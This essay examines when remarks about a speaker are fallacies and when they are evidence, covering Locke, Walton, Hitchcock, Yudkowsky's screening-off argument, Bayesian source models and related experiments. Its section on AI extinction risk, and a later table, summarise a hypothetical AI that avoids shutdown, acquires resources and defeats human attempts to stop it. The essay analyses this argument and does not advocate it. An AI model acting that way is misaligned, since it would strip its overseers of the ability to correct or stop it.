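# Whether to trust an argument for its content or for who makes it

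## When a remark about the speaker is a fallacy and when it is evidence

In an ad hominem (Latin for "to the person"), someone replies to a claim or argument by citing facts about the person who made it, such as their character, interests or past conduct. Logic textbooks have listed it among the fallacies since the late nineteenth century. Yet courts let lawyers question a witness's honesty, and most patients would trust a doctor's diagnosis less if they learned that the doctor had bought the medical degree. Whether such a reply is a mistake or evidence depends mostly on what grounds the speaker has given the hearer for believing them.

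Suppose Dana tells a neighbour, Paul, that the town's tap water contains more lead than the law allows. Paul answers, "You sell water filters." The remark is true, and it gives Paul a reason to rely less on Dana's word, because a filter seller gains from saying this even if it is false. Dana then adds that the legal limit is 10 micrograms of lead per litre and that the town's latest test report, which anyone can read, gives 14. If the report does give that figure, the conclusion follows whether or not Dana sells filters.

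### Argument and testimony

Dana's first statement was testimony, which a speaker asks the hearer to accept on the speaker's word. The second was an argument, which offers premises in support of a conclusion and which a hearer can in principle check without trusting the speaker. The philosopher David Hitchcock makes the same distinction in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, where he points out that someone who doubts a bare assertion is responding to a statement, not to an argument.

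A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Paul might start with a credence of 5 percent that the water breaks the limit, and Dana's word alone might raise it to 8 percent. Deference means adopting another person's credence because it is theirs, as Paul would do if he asked a chemist friend and adopted the friend's figure. If Paul reads the town's report, he is not deferring to Dana, but he is relying on the laboratory that tested the water, and most arguments about the world depend on testimony at some point.

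The appeal to an expert shows why facts about a speaker bear on testimony. According to Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, an expert's word is good evidence when the expert is competent, sincere and fair to the evidence on the other side. Proof that someone falls short on any of these must then count against their word, and an ad hominem that supplies such proof is relevant. Examples include a fake degree, a run of wildly wrong predictions and a financial stake. Such proof weakens the support that the person's word gives the claim, but it does not change whether the claim is true. Dana's business has no bearing on whether the water is clean, and only gives Paul a reason to look for a second source before believing her.

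Arguments are different because the speaker gives the reasons. Personally attacking someone who has presented a valid syllogism does not make the syllogism invalid, and, as Aikin adds, praising the speaker's expertise would not make it more valid.

In practice, the arguer's character can still matter after the argument has been stated, and Aikin gives several situations in which it does. A hearer who cannot follow every step of a long technical derivation may fairly wonder whether the vocabulary hides a gap, which is more likely if the author is insincere. Character also matters when new information could overturn an argument, because the arguer might leave that information out. For example, young adults with book bags on a campus are probably students, unless they are wearing visitor badges. Similarly, Dana could have quoted the one bad report in a year of good ones, and a hearer couldn't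 tell from the figure 14. The consequences of error matter too, since a person who profits from a policy whether or not it works may accept a weaker case for it than the people who have to live under it.

In each of these situations, the hearer takes some part of the argument on trust without checking it. That part is still testimony, so the speaker's honesty matters as it would for any other testimony. If Paul reads all twelve monthly reports himself, Dana's trade no longer matters. Probability theorists call this relation screening off.

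### Locke's ad hominem and the modern kinds

Before *ad hominem* came to mean a personal attack, John Locke used it to mean "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions" (*Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, book IV, chapter xvii). It was one of four sorts of argument that he said people use to win assent or at least to silence opposition. In the *argumentum ad verecundiam*, the speaker cites authorities whom it would seem immodest to contradict. In the *ad ignorantiam*, the speaker demands that the opponent accept a proof or produce a better one. Locke thought only the fourth, the *ad judicium*, which uses proofs from the foundations of knowledge or probability, brings true instruction.

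To illustrate an ad hominem in this older sense, suppose Paul has always said that the town must repair any breach of a safety rule at once, whatever the cost. Dana, who may privately think the lead limit is too strict, points out that Paul's principle now requires the town to replace its pipes. Paul has to accept this, give up the principle or find a flaw in the inference. A neighbour who never held the principle learns nothing from Dana's argument about what the town should do.

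Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, traces this usage from Aristotle through Aquinas and Galileo to Locke and finds no hint of personal attack in it. Aristotle had contrasted absolute proof with proof relative to a particular person. Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* (1826) was apparently the first work to call such an argument a fallacy, and only when someone presents it as if it had proved the conclusion to everyone. By 1882 William Stanley Jevons was defining the ad hominem as an argument that rests on the character or position of the people involved, and illustrating it with the instruction to a barrister: "No case; abuse the plaintiff's attorney." Locke treated personal attack as a separate matter. Longaker, in *The Unethical Ad Hominem*, finds that in the public quarrels over religious toleration Locke objected on ethical grounds to guilt by association,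 because it threatened open debate, but put up with other attacks that a modern logician might fault.

Modern textbooks usually distinguish three kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example of each:

- The abusive kind cites a bad quality of the speaker. Someone rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because Thompson was once arrested for hunting without a licence. The plan may still be very good.
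- The circumstantial kind alleges that self-interest or bias explains the speaker's position. Someone dismisses a factory owner's pollution studies as self-serving, although the studies may be sound. "You sell water filters" belongs here.
- The *tu quoque* ("you too") points to a mismatch between the speaker's words and deeds. Someone ignores a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour does not exercise.

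Politicians often use the *tu quoque*. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* quotes a defence of the United States Emergency Tariff Act of 1921, according to which Democrats had no right to complain that the tariff would raise the cost of living, because that cost had reached its highest point ever under a recent Democratic administration. The earlier high had no bearing on whether the tariff would raise prices.

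Poisoning the well differs from these mainly in that the attack comes before the person has spoken, so that the audience discounts whatever follows. Paul would be doing this if he opened a public meeting by announcing that nothing a filter seller says about water is worth hearing. Dana would then have trouble getting anyone even to look at the test report. A similar attack disqualifies a person from a topic because of their situation, such as telling a childless taxpayer to keep out of a debate about schools. Krabbe and Walton (1993) examine this as a separate type in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*

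### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as settling whether it is true. It is broader than the ad hominem, because the origin need not be a discreditable person. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream, yet benzene does have that structure. Origins do matter when a belief has nothing else to support it. If Paul thought the water was bad only because of a horoscope, learning this would give him good reason to drop his confidence, but not to think the water was clean.

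C. S. Lewis named one common form of the mistake in his essay *Bulverism* (1944). Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The Bulverist assumes that the opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining the error. Lewis had in mind followers of Freud and Marx, who traced other people's opinions to complexes or class interest. He asked them whether all thoughts are tainted at the source in this way or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue. If all thoughts are tainted and the taint makes them untrue, then Freudianism and Marxism are untrue too. If the taint doesn't make a thought untrue, it discredits nobody's opinions. If only some thoughts are tainted, one needs a way to tell which.

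Lewis argues that we should check whether a belief is wrong before using the speaker's motives to explain it. Suppose a man goes through his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Checking his figures will show whether this is wishful thinking, but studying his psychology won't. Once the figures turn out to be wrong, his wishes may help to explain the error. Lewis also noticed that both sides of a dispute can allege motives. People can say that comfortable clergymen had a motive to preach rewards in another world, and others can reply that modern unbelievers have a motive to deny eternal sanctions. Both may be right about the motives, but this doesn't help to settle whether the religion is true.

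The bank example is convincing partly because the accounts can be checked and the arithmetic is easy. A creditor who has to decide tonight whether to lend to this man, without seeing his accounts, would be sensible to ask how often he has imagined money he didn't have. Lewis's rule that one must show *that* a man is wrong before explaining *why* seems correct as a rule about refutation. It is less useful to someone who cannot do the sum and still has to decide how confident to be in the man's claim.

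### Three verdicts on the same reply

Philosophers disagree about whether the ad hominem is a fallacy at all. Their positions differ most clearly when applied to Paul's four words.

On the textbook view, the reply is fallacious because it is irrelevant to the merits of what Dana said. The Ethics Centre's *Ethics explainer ad hominem fallacy* offers a popular test, which is to imagine the claim written down with no author named. If you could not prove it wrong with arguments then, you cannot prove it wrong at all. The test works well for Dana's argument, since a reader who finds the two figures on an unsigned sheet can look up the report. It works badly for her bare testimony, where the only evidence was that a particular person, with some knowledge and some motive, was prepared to say it. Without that person, a slip reading "the water has too much lead" gives the reader almost no evidence.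 The test is also about proving a claim wrong, and Paul can withhold belief without doing that.

Douglas Walton, who spent much of a career on the subject, held that the move is often reasonable. In Walton (2010), *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the direct form has one premise, that a person is of bad character, and one conclusion, that we should not accept the person's argument. Walton treats the step between them as defeasible, meaning that it holds in normal cases and gives way to exceptions, as "birds fly" gives way when the bird is a penguin. A critic tests any actual attack with three questions:

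1. How good is the evidence for the allegation?
2. Is character relevant in this kind of discussion?
3. Does the attacker conclude that the claim is false or worthless, whatever other evidence there is, or only that this person's support for it should carry less weight?

Selling filters is not a character flaw, so Paul's reply fits the scheme only as a hint that Dana may be dishonest. We can still use the questions to judge it. On the first question, Dana does sell filters. On the second, her honesty is relevant while she is asking Paul to take her word, but much less so once he can read the report. On the third, Paul makes a mistake if he concludes "so the water is fine", but not if he concludes "so I would like to see some figures".

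Walton has a separate scheme for the circumstantial ad hominem, his term for the clash between words and deeds that textbooks call *tu quoque*. His example is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. If the child replies "so much for your argument", the child dismisses what may be excellent evidence that smoking damages the lungs. It is reasonable for the child to question the parent's sincerity, and the parent can respond by explaining that nicotine is addictive, which is one more reason never to start. Walton therefore asks, among other things, whether the inconsistency is real and whether further explanation would remove it. If Paul had said "you drink the tap water yourself", Dana might have answered that her tap has a filter.

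The critical questions are probably the most usable tool in this literature, but Paul needs probabilities to work out how much less weight to give Dana's word.

Hitchcock goes further than Walton and denies that there is a distinct ad hominem fallacy. He uses the philosopher Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that occurs with some frequency in real arguments and typically deceives people. By this definition, a move that is sometimes legitimate is not a fallacy, and neither is a mistake that only textbook writers invent. In one of his real examples, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau answered a colleague's correction about an aircraft's range with a joke about the colleague's drinking. The joke was a diversion and contained no reasoning that could be mistaken. In another, a fur-trade official wrote to a newspaper listing Brigitte Bardot's convictions for inciting hatred,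 which challenged her standing as a voice of compassion. Press reports credited her with no arguments, so that standing was the main thing she had brought to the campaign against seal hunting.

Hitchcock's most telling case is a slide from a 2005 talk on climate change, which stated that people with much to lose from a policy change backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock wrote to the speaker, a government scientist named Howard Barker, and suggested that such a remark is meant to warn the audience to examine the critics' arguments with care. Barker replied, "Exactly!" If Paul were also asked what he meant by "You sell water filters", Hitchcock would expect him to say that he wanted to be careful. If Paul did conclude that the water was clean, Hitchcock would agree that he had reasoned badly, but would add that real people hardly ever do this and that nobody would be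 fooled by it.

That last claim is the weak part of the case. Hitchcock's examples, read charitably, show what the attackers intended, but the damage may happen in the audience. Aikin describes how insults make arguing so unpleasant that the opponent gives up, and onlookers take the silence for agreement. In front of a friendly crowd, an attack also marks the target as the sort of person who cannot be allowed to be right, and warns everyone present that they will be treated the same way if they side with the target. A listener can come away disbelieving the target's claim even though no one stated the bad inference, so its absence from the transcript proves little.

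The dispute is largely about a label. Textbook writers, Walton and Hitchcock all refuse to infer "the water is fine" from "Dana sells filters", and Walton and Hitchcock both accept the inference to "check before believing Dana". They differ in substance over how often people make the bad inference, and the cautious position looks better supported. Even Walton, the best-known defender of the reasonable uses of personal attack, calls it "inherently dangerous and emotional" in *Personal attack in argumentation* (2012).

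Aikin also urges caution among people who complain about such attacks. When they infer from their opponents' insults that the other side has no better arguments and that their own case must therefore be strong, some of their confidence may come from annoyance at what they have read. In a 2014 experiment that Aikin cites, Anderson and colleagues gave readers a balanced article about nanotechnology and showed some of them hostile comments beneath it. Among readers who already held a view, those who saw the comments became more extreme in it than those who did not. Partisans also tend to find their own side's personal remarks relevant and the other side's fallacious. Aikin advises leaving such remarks alone when other evidence is available.

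### The dispute over AI and extinction

Few current controversies contain as many remarks about the speaker as the one over AI extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI will kill all or nearly all humans. The usual argument for it has several steps. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at almost all intellectual work, and they may succeed. No one has a reliable method to ensure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intend. A system with other goals would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both are useful for nearly any goal. If it were capable enough, it could defeat human attempts to stop it, and its actions could kill people as a side effect, even if it had no hostility toward them. People who take the argument seriously put the risk anywhere from a few percent to near certainty. Critics doubt that AI systems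 will have such goals, expect engineers to find and correct the faults along the way, or think the subject draws attention from harms that AI is already doing.

Two overlapping groups did much to develop and spread the argument. The rationalists are a community that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the internet forum LessWrong, and they have a strong interest in probability and errors of human judgement. The effective altruists belong to a movement that took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford. It tries to work out, using evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good with money and careers. Many effective altruists came to rank AI among the most pressing problems, and donors from the movement have paid for a good deal of the research on it. Many people who worry about extinction belong to neither group.

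Credentials do not separate the two sides of the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but LeCun thinks the fear is misplaced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also warns of extinction, has no university degree. Marc Andreessen, who published a long essay against the fear in 2023, is a technology investor with no research career in AI. Critics say that the people who warn of extinction are advertising the power of their own products or that they form a cult, and those people reply that their critics have money in the industry.

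## How argument and authority combine in probability

Paul should give Dana's word less weight once he knows that she sells water filters, and Bayes' rule lets him work out how much less. The rule is a theorem of probability theory that bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman, and it is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because the claim is true in one case for every nine in which it is false. To take account of new evidence, one multiplies:

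new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In symbols it is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), where H is the claim, E is the evidence and the upright bar means "given". When Dana's word raised Paul's credence from 5 to 8 percent, he was treating her complaint of lead as about 1.65 times as likely with bad water as with good water.

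A ratio of 1 leaves a credence where it was, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Dana's trade might lead Paul to disregard her statement or to conclude that the water is fine, and these two conclusions require different ratios. If she would say that the water was bad whatever was in it, the ratio is 1 and he learns nothing about the water from her statement. To conclude that the water is fine, he needs a ratio below 1, which means that Dana would be more likely to complain about clean water than about dirty water, and selling filters gives her no reason to do that.

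Paul can multiply the ratios of two pieces of evidence only if they are independent given the truth, meaning that if he already knew whether the claim was true, learning one would not change the probability of the other. Two newspapers that print the same agency report are not independent in this way, so he should count them as one piece of evidence.

### The geologist and the delinquent

The same condition explains why a good argument can make its author's credentials almost irrelevant. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes Arthur, who hears two surprising claims about rocks, both without reasons. Arthur gives a 90 percent probability to the claim from Barry, a famous geologist, and 10 percent to the claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. He then hears two surprising claims about physics, this time with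 reasons. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's explanation involves several leaps of faith. Both insist that they couldn't give anyone a better explanation. Arthur gives David's claim 90 percent and Ernie's 10 percent.

Now Arthur asks for the missing information. Barry and Charles write out full technical cases that are equally good and have accurate references. David and Ernie have much the same credentials. If Arthur can follow the technical material, Barry should keep at most a minor advantage over Charles, but David should still be far ahead of Ernie.

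Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal chain:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe it. Someone who knows only that an expert believes the claim can reason backwards along the chain, from the belief to the probable existence of a good argument, and from there to the probable truth of the claim. Someone who has examined the argument already knows the middle link, so the expert's belief has nothing to add:

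P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The essay illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When the sprinkler is on, the pavement is slippery with probability 90 percent, so a person who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. A person who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 percent, and learning that it is night should not change that. To conclude this, one has to know that night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler, which cannot be worked out from the figures 90 and 9 alone.

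The equation does not hold if argument and authority are swapped. Experts sometimes accept bad arguments and overlook good ones, so the argument still provides evidence even when the expert's belief is known.

### A worked example

Suppose an article argues that a town's bridge cannot safely carry the lorries that use it. Before reading the article, a reader puts the probability that this is true at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The author is either a structural engineer or a shopkeeper with no engineering training.

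At first the reader knows only who wrote the article and what it concludes. If an engineer is eight times as likely to assert that conclusion when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 8 to 9, a credence of 47 percent. If the ratio for the shopkeeper is 1.25, because untrained people worry about sound bridges almost as often as about weak ones, the odds become 1.25 to 9, or 12 percent.

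A reader who is also an engineer then checks the whole calculation and finds it good. Some false claims also have arguments this good, because an estimate of how far the steel has rusted can be reasonable and still wrong. If 90 percent of true claims of this kind have such an argument and 5 percent of false ones do, the ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. The odds become 18 to 9, a probability of 67 percent, whoever wrote the article. This last step assumes the chain, in which the author's assertion depends on the state of the bridge only through the argument the reader has checked. The assertion therefore has a ratio of 1 once the reader knows how good the argument is. A reader who multiplied 18 by 8 would count the same evidence twice and arrive at 94 percent.

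Another reader can confirm the arithmetic and the weights of the lorries, but can't tell whether the formula for rusted steel is the right one. Plenty of bad arguments would pass such a check, so we assume that passing it has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If the check and the author's assertion are independent given the truth, this reader can multiply their ratios. The odds are then (1.8 × 8) to 9 if the author is the engineer, a probability of 62 percent, and (1.8 × 1.25) to 9 if the author is the shopkeeper, a probability of 20 percent.

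| What the reader has to go on | Engineer wrote it | Shopkeeper wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion alone | 47% | 12% |
| The assertion and a partial check | 62% | 20% |
| A check of the whole argument | 67% | 67% |

The author matters at least as much after the partial check as before it. The odds with the engineer are still 6.4 times the odds with the shopkeeper, and the gap in probability grew from 35 to 42 percentage points.

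The middle row assumes independence, which is a strong assumption. It would be reasonable if the engineer had inspected the bridge in person and would have said the same without the calculation. It fails if the engineer believes the claim because of the same argument that the reader can only partly check, as in Yudkowsky's chain. Suppose an engineer asserts the claim 60 percent of the time when the argument for it is good and 4 percent of the time when it is bad, and the reader's check passes every good argument and half of the bad ones. Taken separately, the two pieces of evidence still have ratios of 8 and about 1.8. Together they have a ratio of about 11 instead of 14.4, so the reader should stop at 55 percent. The shopkeeper's figure stays at about 20 percent. In this version, nothing the engineer says can take the reader past 67 percent, because it can at most show that the argument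 is good.

All these ratios are assumptions. In practice, the hardest thing to know may be whether one's own check deserves a ratio of 18 or 1.8, which the next section discusses.

### Where the chain breaks

The screening-off equation holds only if every route from the truth to the expert's belief passes through the argument the hearer has examined. In the essay, Ernie guarantees this by assuring Arthur that he has given the best explanation he can, including every step he took and any authorities he relied on. Few authors could honestly say that. The engineer may have seen cracks on a site visit and left them out to keep a newspaper article to 800 words. The cracks would then have influenced the engineer's belief about the bridge without the reader knowing about them, so the engineer's word is still some evidence after the reader has checked everything in the article.

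Missing counterevidence has a similar effect. Perhaps old bridges of this type regularly carry twice their calculated load in tests. An engineer would probably know this and would either address it or not write the article, while the shopkeeper may never have heard of it. The same article is therefore better evidence when it comes from the engineer. Yudkowsky makes this point himself, and adds that hearing the evidence an author did consider cannot remove the problem.

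An author may also choose which arguments to show. In the worked example, 5 percent of false claims have a good argument behind them. A campaigner could commission twenty separate analyses of a safe bridge, each with a 5 percent chance of giving an alarming result by honest error, and publish only an alarming one. The chance of getting at least one is 64 percent. If the bridge were weak, the campaigner would almost certainly get one, so the published analysis has a ratio of about 1.6, compared with 18 if it were the only analysis commissioned. A reader who checks every line and finds no mistake should raise the probability that the bridge is weak from 10 percent to about 15 percent. Even a reader who understands the argument perfectly therefore has reason to consider how its author searched for it.

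Some steps in an argument also rest on trained judgement. A radiologist can show a patient the shadow on an X-ray and explain why it looks malignant. The patient sees the same shadow but can't tell how often shadows like it turn out to be harmless. Yudkowsky writes that judging the strength of an inference may require intuitions that one can't duplicate without the same thirty years of experience.

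The argument for AI extinction risk contains several steps that nobody can derive from agreed premises. One is whether a very capable system would keep the goals its makers intended, and people who have spent their careers building such systems disagree about it. A reader can therefore understand every sentence of the argument and still have only partly checked it. Expert judgement then keeps some of its weight, whichever conclusion the expert draws.

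For reasons like these, Yudkowsky does not claim that the weight of authority ever drops to zero. He compares himself with E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a standard work on probability. He says that if both made the same statement about Bayesian probability, people should believe it slightly more from Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience. This advantage is small, and a stronger argument can easily outweigh it. Yudkowsky says he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

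### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Argument Screens Off Authority* that the situation it describes hardly ever arises. He said that only a few technical areas have a substantial audience able to understand a full technical argument with references, and that even there people seldom bother to present one. He added that those who do appear to present one often give only a small fraction of what convinced them.

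Yudkowsky answered that this was "surely true", then made a different claim, that people by default give too much credence to authority when they can partially evaluate the arguments. He wrote that experts follow the herd and errors in mathematics go unnoticed, so it is wiser as a general rule to try to rely harder on argument wherever one can. He made an exception for plausible verbal arguments from a non-expert against mathematics that the hearer can't follow. Another comment in the thread gave global warming as a case where the advice fails, because there are so many relevant observations that trying to check them all will work even worse than trying to decide which authority to trust.

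Hanson questions how often the equation's condition holds, not the equation itself. He seems to be right about that, and Yudkowsky's reply concedes it. The worked example gives little support to the remaining advice, which is for people who have only partly checked an argument, since the second reader would make a serious mistake by ignoring who wrote the article. The advice would still be useful if people habitually give authority too much weight. A commenter who returned to the thread seventeen years later thought the opposite had become common, arguing that popular cranks are good at debate, most experts are not, and audiences tend to believe they understand the technical arguments when they don't.

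### Modelling a source whose reliability is unknown

The ratios of 8 and 1.25 are for a reader who knows how reliable each author is. But usually a hearer has to judge the claim and the speaker at the same time. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modeled this problem in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Collins, Hahn and colleagues described and tested the model in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018). In the model's simplest form, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and in effect flips a coin to decide what to say. The hearer doesn't know which sort is speaking and starts with a probability for each.

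Suppose a stranger tells Paul something he had thought 10 percent likely, and Paul thinks the stranger is 60 percent likely to be reliable. Assume a reliable source would assert the claim if and only if it were true, and an unreliable one would have a 50 percent chance of asserting it either way. The chance of hearing the claim is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if it is true, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so Paul's credence rises from 10 to 31 percent.

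Paul's opinion of the stranger changes too. An unlikely claim is more likely to come from a coin flip than from knowledge, so by the same arithmetic the probability that the stranger is reliable falls from 60 to 23 percent. If the stranger had said something Paul already thought 90 percent likely, it would have risen to 73 percent. The truth of the claim and the reliability of the stranger were independent before the report, but the report links them, just as two dice rolls are independent until you know their sum.

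It is therefore reasonable to think less of people for saying things that seem wildly improbable. But the figure of 31 percent already allows for the chance that the stranger is unreliable. If Paul discounts the same statement again, using the lowered figure of 23 percent, he will end at 15 percent and will have mistakenly counted his initial doubt twice. People make the same mistake when they dismiss a warning because only cranks believe it, and their evidence that the believers are cranks is that they believe the warning.

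Doubt about a source also limits how far its assertions can move a hearer. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) calculated how far evidence with ratios from 2.25 to almost ten trillion should move a hearer who starts at 50 percent and thinks the source is 60 percent likely to be reliable. As the evidence gets stronger, the hearer's credence approaches certainty if the source is fully reliable, but levels off if the source is in doubt. In the coin-flip version above, it cannot pass 80 percent. To raise it further, the source has to offer something the hearer can check independently, because more impressive claims will not help.

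Other models divide reliability into parts. In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) turned critical questions of the kind Walton had drawn up for appeals to experts into a network of probabilities. They separated expertise, which determines whether the speaker's beliefs are accurate, from trustworthiness, which determines whether the speaker reports those beliefs honestly. An honest novice and a lying expert are both poor sources, but for different reasons. If Paul knows that a speaker is well informed but lying, he may learn something by believing the opposite of what the speaker says.

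### Whether people reason this way

Psychologists have tested these models since the 2000s. Earlier research on persuasion mostly treated source and content as alternatives. In a 1981 study by Richard Petty and colleagues, people responded mainly to the reliability of the source when the topic had little personal relevance to them, and responded to the strength of the arguments when it mattered to them. Under the Bayesian models, people who attend to both should combine them, and the effect of one should vary with the level of the other.

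Hahn and colleagues looked for such an interaction in two experiments. In the first, 97 sixth-form students at three schools in South Wales read short dialogues. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments have found no side effects. Dave had read about either one experiment or fifty, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings, but the source had the larger effect. The two also interacted, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* were more convincing than one would expect from adding the separate effects.

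The second experiment measured changes in people's own beliefs. At Cardiff University, 120 undergraduates in six groups of twenty rated a fictitious energy drink called Fizz before and after reading a recommendation. It came from either an independent consumer watchdog or the same sort of circular email. The strongest version cited scientific tests in which athletes ran 6 percent faster over 200 metres, the middle version cited praise from sportspeople, and the weakest described the tingle of the bubbles. The source made a significant difference only for the middle version, which was more persuasive when it came from the watchdog.

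Hahn and colleagues treat both results as support for the Bayesian account. The results do count against a rule that simply adds points for the source to points for the content, but they are a weak test of any more specific claim. The source mattered most when the evidence was strong in the first experiment and when it was middling in the second, and the account can fit either pattern, depending on how far up the scale people already are. The readers of the strongest Fizz text also may not have reasoned well. They could not check the figures, and the sender of a junk email can invent a test result as easily as a slogan, so the email should have persuaded them much less than the watchdog did. With twenty people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect such a difference.

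Collins and colleagues tested whether knowing the speaker changes how convincing people find a claim, and whether hearing the claim changes how they rate the speaker. In their first experiment, 99 people rated how convincing six claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. One claim, about the best remedy for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points. Another 131 people rated the speakers before and after hearing the claims. Unexpected claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a cough, lowered the speakers' ratings by 1.12 points, and expected claims raised them by 0.45. When they repeated this second part with 79 people recruited online, expected claims again raised the ratings, but the fall for unexpected claims shrank to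 0.2 points and was too uncertain to confirm.

The most surprising result came from the unreliable speakers, whose statements lowered ratings by 0.72 points in the first experiment and by 1.73 in the online repetition. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a thoroughly unreliable source answers at random, so its statements should leave belief unchanged. Participants instead responded as if a drug addict's recommendation were evidence against the thing recommended. A rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows for this, because it includes sources whose statements are more often false than true. But nothing about Michael suggested that he was wrong about cough remedies more often than chance would predict. Many participants seem to have inferred from a discreditable fact about the speaker that the claim was false, an inference Hitchcock thought people hardly ever make. A more charitable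 reading, which the design cannot separate from the first, is that they initially rated the bare claim as though an ordinary person had made it, and then withdrew the trust they had extended to that person.

Other experiments compared people's answers with a model's exact numerical predictions. In two experiments, Harris and colleagues asked people how convincing a claim was after an expert had endorsed it, and the answers were broadly consistent with their model. It accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the variation in average ratings between conditions, although the researchers had adjusted some of its values to fit the data. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, made no such adjustments. They asked 145 British participants for their assumptions about each source, then calculated what those assumptions implied about a policy that the source had called beneficial or harmful.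 The sources were construction workers and heads of policy research institutes, some of them partisan, in an imaginary democracy.

The calculated averages were within 5 points of the actual ones, on a 100-point scale, in nine of the twelve conditions, and within 10 points in the rest. They accounted for 95 percent of the variation between conditions. Individual answers were much noisier. Their correlation with the calculated answers was 0.61, so the model explained a little over a third of the variation among them. The model also slightly misestimated the size of each main effect. For example, expertise moved people about 3 points more than their stated assumptions warranted.

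On this evidence, people combine source and content in roughly the direction that the models require, and groups do it more accurately than individuals. None of these experiments shows whether people let a good argument screen off its author, because participants could not check any of the arguments from beginning to end and had to rely on the word of the watchdog, the journal or the institute director.

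People also don't always give experts the extra weight that the models call for. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) reports five studies of how people revise their views on economic questions after learning the opinions of expert economists or the general public. Participants gave the economists more weight than the public only after the researchers had undermined participants' confidence in their own knowledge. In two of the studies, this worked even when that knowledge was unrelated to economics. The proposed explanation is that people overestimate their own knowledge. In the bridge example, this corresponds to treating a check worth 1.8 as though it were worth 18.

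## Finding out whether you can judge the argument yourself

Your own check of an argument might deserve a likelihood ratio of 18 or of 1.8, depending on how likely you were to notice a mistake if there had been one. If you would have accepted the argument with or without a mistake, you have learned nothing about its conclusion by reading it. You can start by separating the premises you can check from the ones you would have to take on trust.

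### Sorting the premises

Most philosophers who write about this use Alvin Goldman's terms. In *Experts* (2001), he asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. A novice is someone who cannot judge a field's disputed claims from their own knowledge. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice has no personal knowledge of whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, so the novice may be able to check it, immediately or later.

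Some esoteric statements are full of technical vocabulary, so novices know at once that they can't judge them. Others are in plain English. Anyone can understand "Steel this rusty has lost a third of its strength", but only someone who knows about steel can tell whether it is true. The plain ones probably mislead readers more often, because understanding a sentence feels much like checking it.

A novice may also be unable to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray supports a radiologist's diagnosis. Goldman points out that when an expert says her evidence strongly supports her conclusion, her opponent will commonly dispute this, and the novice is badly placed to tell who is right.

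The usual argument for AI extinction risk mixes both kinds of statement, often within a single step:

| Step in the argument | What a general reader can check | What the reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work, and may succeed | The companies' public statements of their aims | Whether their methods can get there |
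| No one has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend | Whether researchers in the field say so | How serious the gaps are, and how soon engineers could close them |
| A system with other goals would have reason to avoid being switched off | The reasoning, which is that a system that is off cannot pursue its goals | Whether systems trained in the usual way have goals of this sort |
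| A capable enough system could defeat human attempts to stop it | Very little | Nearly all of it |

The last step doesn't quite fit Goldman's terms, because he assumes that the experts know things the novice doesn't, and nobody has seen a system of that kind resist an attempt to stop it. Specialists know more than other people about existing systems, but their advantage shrinks as the question moves further from those systems. A novice who can't check this step therefore shouldn't assume that somebody else has checked it.

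### Judging the experts by how they argue

Goldman says a hearer has *direct* argumentative justification for a conclusion when they are justified in believing the premises and can see that the premises support it. Novices who listen to two experts disagree seldom have this, but they may still have *indirect* justification. They observe how the two argue, infer which of them knows more, and conclude that this expert is more likely to be right.

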